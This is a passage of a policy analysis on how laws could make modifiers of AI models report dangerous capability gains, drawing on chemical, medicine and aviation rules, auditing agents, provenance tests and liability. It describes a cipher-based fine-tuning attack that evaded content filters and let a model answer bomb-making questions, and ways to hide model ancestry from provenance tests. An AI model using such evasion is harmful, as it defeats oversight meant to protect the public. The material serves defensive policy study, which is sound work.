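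A company that uses less than one tonne of a chemical substance a year does not have to write its own safety assessment. But reachonline.eu's *Obligation for downstream users to report information* shows that companies relying on certain exemptions, including this one, must still report. This is a precedent for asking small modifiers of AI models for a short notice instead of a full safety case. Tonnage is a sensible threshold for chemicals because less of a substance generally means less exposure. A modifier's size does not limit exposure in the same way, because even a hobbyist can copy a model without limit.

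Article 34, set out in *Duty to communicate information on substances and mixtures up the supply chain* (2020), requires anyone in a chemical supply chain to tell the next company up about new information on a substance's hazardous properties, "regardless of the uses concerned". They must also report anything that casts doubt on the precautions in the data sheet, but only for identified uses. *Duty to communicate information up and down the supply chain*, a guide from the French national research centre (CNRS), defines information as new if the supplier has not provided it and it is not in public databases or literature.

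The phrase about uses would matter a great deal in an AI law. If a company adapted a model for hospitals and noticed that it had become better at explaining how to culture a pathogen, the company would have to report this even if no customer had any use for the skill. But Article 34 does not require companies to look for new hazards, so it has the same weakness as a rule that covers only the gains modifiers know about.

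In chemicals, each company has to inform only its immediate supplier, and distributors pass the information on. A similar rule for AI models would avoid having to decide which earlier developer a modifier should notify when a model has a long ancestry. The maker of a merged model would notify the publisher of each model it merged, and those publishers would notify the publishers of the models they had built on. But while a chemical supplier is a business that has invoiced its customer, the publisher of a model may be an anonymous account on a model hub that nobody has checked for a year. If one publisher didn't respond, the message would go no further up that chain.

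Reports about chemicals are also useful to more people than reports about modified AI models. If a user discovers that a solvent damages the liver, the finding applies to everyone who buys it, because every drum contains the same substance. A capability gain occurs in one modified version of a model, so the original developer can warn others only if the report explains what produced the gain. A modifier would therefore need to disclose more about its own work than a chemical user does.

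### Suspicious customers

The duties described so far depend on honest companies reporting what they have found. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), known as the Explosives Precursors Regulation, instead requires sellers to report buyers. It covers listed chemicals that have ordinary uses but can also be used to make homemade bombs.

Before selling a restricted chemical to a business, the seller must ask for proof of identity, the nature of the business and the intended use, then judge whether the three are consistent. It must keep this information for 18 months. Signs of a suspicious transaction include a customer who cannot plausibly explain the use, wants unusual quantities or combinations, refuses to prove their identity or insists on unusual payment methods. The seller must report a suspicious attempt to buy whether or not it refuses the sale. Online marketplaces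 must also report suspicious transactions and have procedures for detecting them.

This regulation is the best template for hosted fine-tuning, because the provider can ask what the fine-tuned model is for and compare the answer with the training data. A customer who claims to be building a recipe assistant but uploads papers on toxin production would fit its first two signs.

Obtaining open weights involves nothing equivalent to a sale, and one download is enough for any number of modifications, so an unusual quantity can never serve as a warning. Like online marketplaces, model hubs connect suppliers with users, and the regulation is a precedent for placing duties on such intermediaries. But a hub's operator can observe only what people upload and download, while a marketplace's operator can tell when a customer orders three precursors at once.

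Sellers also know which products the rules cover, because the regulation lists the substances and sets concentration limits for the restricted ones. It excludes uniform mixtures of more than five ingredients if each listed substance makes up less than 1%. Lawmakers could list dangerous categories of training data, but they would struggle to set a concentration limit, because a dataset that is 1% pathogen research might be harmless or might contain a protocol that gives a model a dangerous capability.

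The regulation also requires a company that supplies these chemicals to another business to tell that business about the restrictions on sales to the public and the duty to report. This is a precedent for requiring anyone who publishes a modified model to pass on its warnings.

### Changes to medicines and aircraft

In medicine and aviation, regulators sort modifications by risk before they reach the market. Williams and colleagues describe how the EU and UK treat changes to licensed medicines, called variations. A company need only notify the regulator of a minor change, such as a slight adjustment to manufacturing or an editorial correction to the label, but it needs advance approval for a major change that could affect the medicine's safety, quality or effectiveness.

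Aircraft need a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets safety rules, before anyone can use them commercially. A company that wants to modify a certified aircraft, for instance by fitting winglets to save fuel, must get a supplemental type certificate. Regulators treat a change as minor if it does not appreciably affect weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or the way the aircraft operates. For a very extensive change, such as a fundamental redesign of the flight control software, they may require a new type certificate.

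The supplemental certificate is the closer parallel to fine-tuning because the modifier is often not the original manufacturer. The company fitting the winglets must show how they affect the whole aircraft, not only that the winglets themselves are sound. Hacker and Holweg's division of testing lacks this requirement. An equivalent rule for AI would cover capabilities outside the modifier's own field.

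The medicines and aviation systems both depend on a regulator having approved the original product. Approval gives the regulator a detailed description of the product, which serves as a baseline for judging changes, and a company to hold to account. Foundation models do not need approval before release, so there is no licence to vary and no certificate to supplement. Williams and colleagues recognise this and suggest requiring re-approval of major modifications only if the original models also need approval. A safety case or a deposited reference copy could provide part of the baseline, though no regulator would have endorsed either.

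Sorting modifications into tiers would also be harder for AI models. An editorial change to a medicine's label is harmless, and engineers can calculate a winglet's weight and balance before the aircraft flies, but nobody can reliably tell from a description of a dataset how much it will add to a model's skills. A regulator could define a minor modification by its measured effect, as aviation does, but the modifier would then have to test the model to learn which tier applied. The lower tier would still be useful because the modifier could file the result and continue.

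Another approach comes from generic medicines, whose makers have to show that the copy is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength, among other things. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier might have to show that its model meets safety benchmarks as the original does. Equivalence is a natural test for generics because their makers are trying to copy the original, but a modifier wants a different model and would have to show equivalence only in dangerous capabilities.

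That proof takes a large test. Suppose the original and modified models get the same total score on 400 questions, but exactly one model is right on 26% of them, as in the earlier paired example. This result rules out gains above about 5 points, while the same result on 100 questions would rule out only gains above about 10 points.

### Whether people comply

None of these duties seems to have a published compliance rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many events people should have reported, but authorities generally know only how many reports they received.

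Software provides almost no evidence yet. By early October 2026, the duty to notify authorities had applied for less than a month, and the component duty that most resembles an upward report will not apply for more than another year. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the first version of the reporting platform accepts only entries typed into a web form, and voluntary reports will be added in a later phase. The Commission has until September 2028 to assess how well the platform works. Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, give companies a reason to comply, though small firms cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

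The explosives rules have a longer record. According to a European Parliament summary, member states reported that they were learning of more suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts under an earlier regulation from 2013. Sellers may have become more alert, more people may have tried to buy the chemicals, or both. In its proposal for the current regulation, the European Commission acknowledged that people were still using precursors to make bombs. Another Commission document cites reports of criminals looking for precursors online or in countries with looser restrictions. People who modify AI models could avoid a strict national rule even more easily, because they can download weights from anywhere.

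The European Commission evaluated the EU's rules on drug precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, and found large differences between member states in the number of suspicious transactions that companies reported. Member states also differed in the number of staff they assigned, the frequency of inspections, the severity of penalties and their interpretation of the definition of a mixture. The evaluation did not measure how much each factor affected reporting, but it shows that identical legal duties can produce very different numbers of reports. An AI notification duty would probably have the same problem if countries interpreted "modified model" or "marked gain" differently.

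The number of reports would therefore be a poor measure of whether modifiers were complying. The Cyber Resilience Act provides for sweeps, in which authorities check a category of products at the same time and may obtain them under a cover identity. An authority could run a similar sweep of modified models by downloading a random sample from public hubs, testing each model against its original and checking how many of those with a marked gain in dangerous capability had been reported. This would give a compliance rate for public models, but not for private copies.

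## Finding unreported modifications and enforcing the duty

A sweep of public models would show roughly how many modifiers had failed to report. To enforce the duty, an authority must also identify these modifiers and have some way to act against them. They may have left traces with the company that hosted the fine-tuning, the hub that lists the modified model, the cloud provider that rented out the processors or a government institute that tests the model. Most of these organizations can tell that a model was modified more easily than they can tell what effect the modification had.

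### Hosts that inspect the training

A provider of hosted fine-tuning holds the training data, the original model and the modified model, which is everything it needs to compare the two models' capabilities. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured how well a host could use this material to catch malicious customers. The auditing agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, equipped with tools to read the training data, question both models, write code and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and a host could block any job above a chosen score.

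The researchers ran eight malicious jobs and five harmless ones through OpenAI's service and had the agent audit each one 20 times. Every training example in the malicious jobs looked harmless by itself, so basic content filters missed the jobs. One job taught the model a cipher. The modified model seemed fairly safe when asked harmful questions in plain English, but it answered them when they were in cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from the training examples, asked the original and modified models in cipher how to make a bomb, and found that only the modified one answered.

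The table gives the share of malicious audits the agent caught, depending on its tools and on how many false alarms the host would accept.

| Agent's tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, both models and a benchmark adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
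| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The false-alarm rates are rough, because a 1% rate means one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. These rates would still matter in practice. If a host ran 10,000 jobs a month and ten were malicious, an agent with all the tools would catch five or six and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs. Someone would have to review each flagged job before the host closed an account or told a regulator.

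The agent also looked for harmful behaviour rather than new skills. One of the five jobs labelled harmless trained a model on proteins involved in disease. That label was right for the experiment, but a host checking for capability gains would want to test that kind of job. The host could replace the harmful requests with tests of dangerous skills, at least for customers whose data suggests a need. Nobody seems to have published an accuracy figure for such a check.

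Some of the agent's false alarms were useful. Egler and colleagues attribute part of its error rate to cases where it noticed that ordinary fine-tuning had accidentally weakened a model's safety.

### What hub records show

Hugging Face relies on uploaders to tag a model with the name of its parent and the method used to modify it, and many do not. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of modification were empty.

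Model cards, the written descriptions published with models, often do not identify the model that was modified. According to *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), which covers the hub when it was smaller, about 60% of some 800,000 models had no card or an uninformative one. A manual check of 500 cards suggested that fewer than half of the informative ones named the direct parent, which would be at most about a fifth of all models. Many named only the first model in the family. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that documentation gets shorter with each generation, with a parent's card averaging about twice the length of its child's. It also reports that about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them.

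A hub could predict some of the missing entries itself. Most language models come with a configuration file, which the standard software needs to load them. Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers to predict missing entries from the names of the settings in this file and from the model's tags. The classifiers correctly predicted the type of model 97.7% of the time and its intended task 91.3% of the time. Once the researchers had also predicted the missing methods, the number of traceable chains of modification rose from 31,795 to 131,788, though nobody has confirmed the predicted links. A hub could make the same predictions at upload and ask the uploader to correct them.

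The file sometimes contains the parent model's name. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file from a chatbot called rockchatbot, which still includes the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small. A modifier who wanted to hide the connection could delete that line.

### Testing a model's ancestry

If the records are missing or false, a provenance test can check a model's answers for signs of its origin. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, a possible parent and several unrelated "control" models. It counts how often the suspect's next word matches each of the others'. If the suspect matches the possible parent significantly more often than it matches every control, after correcting for the number of comparisons, the test classifies it as a descendant of that parent. On more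 than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90 to 95% of the links the test identified were real, and it found 80 to 90% of the links that existed. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards.

The test can miss a modified model if heavy retraining has left it unlike its parent. It can also wrongly link two medical models that different companies developed independently, if the models give similar answers because they learned from similar texts.

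Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) also found in *Stemma* that a chat format or a different prompt can change a model's wording so much that the comparison fails. Their test instead compares only the answers models choose on multiple-choice questions. It uses 40 questions that the possible parent consistently gets wrong and that an unrelated model rarely gets wrong in the same way. A suspect that repeats these mistakes is probably a relative. In one example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B trained to follow instructions gave the parent's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 10, about what random guessing among four options would produce.

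Across 770 pairs of models, the Stemma test identified 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly linking 1% of unrelated ones. At the same false-alarm rate, Nikolić and colleagues' method identified 19.4%. When every model received its questions without chat formatting, the gap was much smaller, with Stemma at 89.8% and the best older method at 81.6%. Zhang and colleagues designed both the benchmark and Stemma, so an independent comparison would be useful.

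In a large search, even a 1% false positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. If a regulator tested 100,000 models with no declared parent, and 1,000 of them descended from a particular powerful model, the Stemma test would find 878 of these and wrongly flag 990 others. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the score as the sole basis for enforcement. It is better suited to deciding whose records to ask for.

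Cost is not the main obstacle. Checking a suspect model takes about 38 seconds on one graphics processor, so comparing 1.86 million models with a single ancestor would take roughly 20,000 processor-hours, or about $50,000 at the price used earlier. Larger models would take longer, and this estimate excludes download costs.

Deliberate evasion is a bigger problem, and neither team tested it. The Stemma questions come mainly from one public exam set, so a modifier could train a model to answer that set differently. Private questions would make this harder. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes another approach, which compares text from the suspect model with the order in which the original model saw its training examples. An outsider who didn't know that order could not easily imitate or erase its trace in the text, but the test needs the original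 developer's training records.

Even a perfect ancestry test would show only which family a model belongs to. Thousands of harmless translation and customer-service models in that family would give the same result as one fine-tuned on pathogen data.

### Cloud providers and government testers

A company that rents out processors can see how many a customer uses and for how long, but it normally has no reason to look at the data. The $170,000 biology run described earlier would take about 70,000 processor-hours, for example 500 processors for six days. A cloud provider would notice an order of that size, but it would look the same as a harmless job, such as teaching a model Finnish. The fine-tuning in Wei and colleagues' hacking study needed no more than eight hours on one processor, which would cost about $20 and attract no attention.

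Cloud providers could therefore help only with large jobs. They could ask customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power which model they are starting from and what data they will use. They could keep the answers for a regulator, as sellers of explosives precursors must.

A government institute can download a public model, turn off its refusals and test it with sensitive questions that few private modifiers can obtain. It could not test private copies, but apart from the host, it is the only one of these observers that could measure the gain directly. An institute that tested ten models a week would cover 520 a year, or about 0.03% of the models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. It would have to choose them carefully, starting with descendants of the most capable originals and models whose cards mention hazardous data. It should also test some at random to learn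 what its selection rules miss.

### Regulators and hubs

Once a regulator suspects that a modified model should have been reported, its easiest step is to write to the publisher and ask for the test results. An honest publisher that had misunderstood the rule would probably reply. If the publisher refuses, the regulator could run its own tests, restrict the model or impose a fine. Each step takes staff time, and Williams and colleagues point out that the workload grows with the number of modifiers. A duty on original developers would cover perhaps a few dozen companies, while a duty on modifiers could cover thousands, many of them individuals with no legal department or address on file.

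Hubs can stop distributing a model without knowing who modified it. Hacker and Holweg suggest giving AI hosting services duties like those the EU's Digital Services Act places on online platforms, including moderating some content, publishing transparency reports and giving people a way to flag harm. Under such duties, a hub that received a credible test result would have to consider removing the model.

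After a hub removes a modified model, the modifier can upload it again under another name or on another site. The hub could use a provenance test to look for re-uploads. It also needs an appeal procedure, because a mistaken removal would break products that rely on the model.

### Contracts and licences

Against a modifier who doesn't report changes, the audit right is the most useful of the contract clauses Orrick suggests, because it lets the provider inspect training records without first persuading a court or regulator to act.

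Open-weight models reach people the developer doesn't know, and licence terms get lost as the models are passed on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compares the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and finds that they differ in 15% of pairs. The changes tend to be from restrictive to permissive licences. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on a copy of the agreement, but people most often replace it with the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which requires that. Ajibode and colleagues found incompatible licences in more than a third of the licence patterns they traced, most often a commercial licence on a model whose parent forbade commercial use.

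A reporting clause could disappear in the same way if one modifier replaced the original licence with the MIT licence, and the next modifier might never learn that the clause had existed. An open-source developer that adds a general reporting clause also risks losing its exemptions under the AI Act, which makes the clause least likely to appear in open-source models, where it is most needed.

Breaches are also hard to punish. Nikolić and colleagues mention reports that someone used Llama 3.1 for military operations in violation of its licence. A developer that discovered a breach of a reporting clause would have trouble showing that the missing report had cost it money, so it would have little reason to sue.

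### Liability for harm

Liability law can apply to a modifier whom no regulator noticed, but only after someone is hurt. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, covers software, including AI models. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market also counts as a manufacturer under the directive.

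The directive relies on product safety law to define a substantial modification. Hacker and Holweg argue that the relevant law for AI is the AI Act, because it is more specific than the EU's general product safety rules. If they are right, any modifier who becomes a provider under the AI Act would also become a manufacturer under the directive, provided the directive's other conditions hold. Courts have had little chance to rule on this.

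How many modifiers the argument covers depends on which test for providers the courts accept. Under the Commission's one-third criterion, hardly any modifier would become a manufacturer. Under Hacker and Holweg's own test, which adds consequence scanning, manufacturers would include people who fine-tune on risky data, remove safeguards by changing the weights or distil a model, even with little computation. The company that trained a model on hazardous biology data would be a manufacturer, but a hobbyist who uploads a model for free might not be, because that may not count as making it available on the market.

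If someone uses the biology model to make a toxin and the victims sue, Hacker and Holweg would divide responsibility by comparing the modified model with the original. The original developer would be liable only if the original model gave the harmful answer in a statistically significant number of cases. If both the original developer and the modifier contributed, the victims could claim the full sum from either. The directive makes some of this easier to prove by presuming defects and causes in certain cases that involve machine learning.

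The directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Other harms fall under national tort law, where the victim usually has to prove fault. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to look to the AI Act when deciding how careful a company should have been. They also note that some countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, allow claims for damages when a company breaks a law that protects individuals. Breaching a notification duty by failing to report a known capability gain could strengthen a victim's case in the same way.

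*Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Leyi Zhang, 2026) proposes treating fine-tuning as a change to what a model can do, instead of an ordinary use of it, and requiring modifiers to disclose risks and keep records. The proposal would also apply an objective standard to whether a modifier could have foreseen an expansion in capability. This would reduce the advantage of never testing, because a company could not use its own ignorance as an excuse.

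Reports would also affect the recipient's liability. Hacker and Holweg describe a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew that its search suggestions were defaming people. By the same reasoning, an original developer or hub that ignored a credible report of a dangerous capability gain could be at fault. This would encourage recipients to act on reports, but it would also give them a reason not to offer a reporting channel, so a law would have to require one.

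The main weakness of liability is that a three-person company could not pay for the damage from a major attack, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it deters a large firm with assets to lose.

### How a rule for modifiers can change developers' behaviour

An enforceable duty on modifiers could also lead original developers to do less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with game theory, the mathematics of how self-interested parties respond to one another. In the simplest version of their model, a developer first brings a product to some level of safety, and a modifier can then raise it further. They share revenue that grows with the final level of safety, and each pays a cost equal to the square of what it adds. If the developer adds *d*, the modifier adds *m* and they split the revenue equally:

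developer's profit = ½(*d* + *m*) − *d*²

modifier's profit = ½(*d* + *m*) − *m*²

Without any rule, the developer and the modifier each add 0.25 to the product's safety, bringing it to 0.50. Suppose a regulator requires the modifier's finished product to reach 0.40. The product already exceeds that level, but the developer can now add nothing and rely on the modifier to reach 0.40 alone, since the modifier still makes a small profit by complying. The developer saves its costs and earns slightly more than before, while the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

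| Rule | Developer adds | Modifier adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Modifier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Modifier must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Modifier must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and modifier 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A stricter rule for the modifier alone raises safety, but the modifier bears almost all the cost. The last rule doubles safety and leaves both companies better off. Each company would invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the rule ensures that it can. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind where the two companies share revenue, some weak minimum for the modifier backfires. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire.

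In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer cautions that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether regulators should use audits, liability or something else. The model assumes that everyone complies, which is doubtful for modifiers who are hard to find. The proof also requires the developer to take a share of the modifier's revenue, which fits hosted AI models and commercial licences. A developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from modified versions.

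Within those limits, the result suggests that if modifiers had to test for dangerous gains and original developers had no matching duty, a hosting provider might cut back its own testing and leave the work to customers who know less about the model. Also requiring the provider to publish baseline scores and warnings would prevent that.

### Anonymous and foreign modifiers

Governments have much more power over hosted models than over published weights, because no government can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence to export two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched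 the models off for customers worldwide. A few weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which overtook Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard within a day, according to The Wire China. Moonshot then published K3's weights.

If a US security company fine-tunes K3 to find software flaws, sending a full report to the original developer would mean telling a Chinese company how to make its model better at hacking. The US government might well object. The company should report to US authorities, who can decide what to pass on.

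An ancestry test can work without the cooperation of an original developer abroad. The Stemma test needs detailed output from the possible parent, which anyone with the weights can produce, and its benchmark includes several models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The test based on training order, however, would be impossible unless the developer shared its records.

A model's size may also make unreported modifications a little easier to find. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, it would take about 70 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it, so most people who wanted to fine-tune it would have to rent them. A cloud provider in a country with a notification law could then ask them questions. Smaller models, including any distilled from K3, would not need that much hardware.

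A modifier in a country without such a law has no duty to report, and a foreign regulator can rarely fine them. The regulator can act against companies within its reach, such as a hub that distributes the model or a firm that sells a product built on it. The law could require importers to show that someone had tested the modified model, so that the duty would also cover imported products. If the modifier is anonymous, removing the model from the hub may be the only possible sanction. Hubs could check the identity of people who publish models derived from the most capable ones, but people with something to hide would publish elsewhere.

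China could impose its own notification duty. According to Leyi Zhang, China's generative AI rules provide a basis for holding modifiers responsible but no specific way to do so. President Xi Jinping urged support for open-source AI the day after K3's release, though The Wire China suggests that limits on open-weight models may now be necessary.

### Rewarding reports and punishing silence

Because detection is patchy, penalties alone would have to be very large to make companies report. Suppose reporting would delay a start-up's release and cost it $50,000, and a company that stays silent has a 2% chance of being caught. The expected fine exceeds the cost of reporting only if the fine is more than $2.5 million, above the $1 million that California can seek per violation under its current law. If free testing and a quick response cut the cost of reporting to $5,000, a fine of just over $250,000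 would be enough. Making reporting cheaper and safer is therefore likely to achieve more than raising fines, at least until detection improves.

A safe harbour that protects prompt, honest reporters from fines and from losing access to the original model would need limits. It should not cover a company that reports a dangerous gain and then releases the model anyway, so protection could depend on holding back the release until the recipient of the report replies or a short deadline passes. It should also leave victims free to sue, since otherwise a company could escape liability for harming people by filing a one-page notice.

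Confidentiality matters most to companies that compete with the recipient of the notification. Modifiers could show their evidence to a neutral third party, as Hacker and Holweg suggest for original developers. This would let them prove a capability gain without giving a rival their training data. Because fewer people would then learn about the danger, the third party would need authority to alert others when the risk is serious.

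A company that reports a dangerous capability may create evidence against itself. EU law partly offsets this risk, because the product liability directive can presume that a machine-learning product was defective unless its maker shows otherwise. Hacker and Holweg therefore advise companies to keep thorough records. A company that modified a model and kept no records may be in a worse position than one that can show it reported and controlled the gain in capability.

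Penalties are still needed for modifiers who know about a gain and hide it. A regulator could set a small fine for a late report and a much larger one for deleting test results or giving a false account of a model's ancestry. Those acts leave evidence, so it is easier to prove them than to prove that a company should have noticed a gain. When the duty takes effect, modifiers could have a few months to report, without penalty, gains in models they have already released. Otherwise, a company that feared punishment for its old models would have a reason to hide gains in its new ones too.
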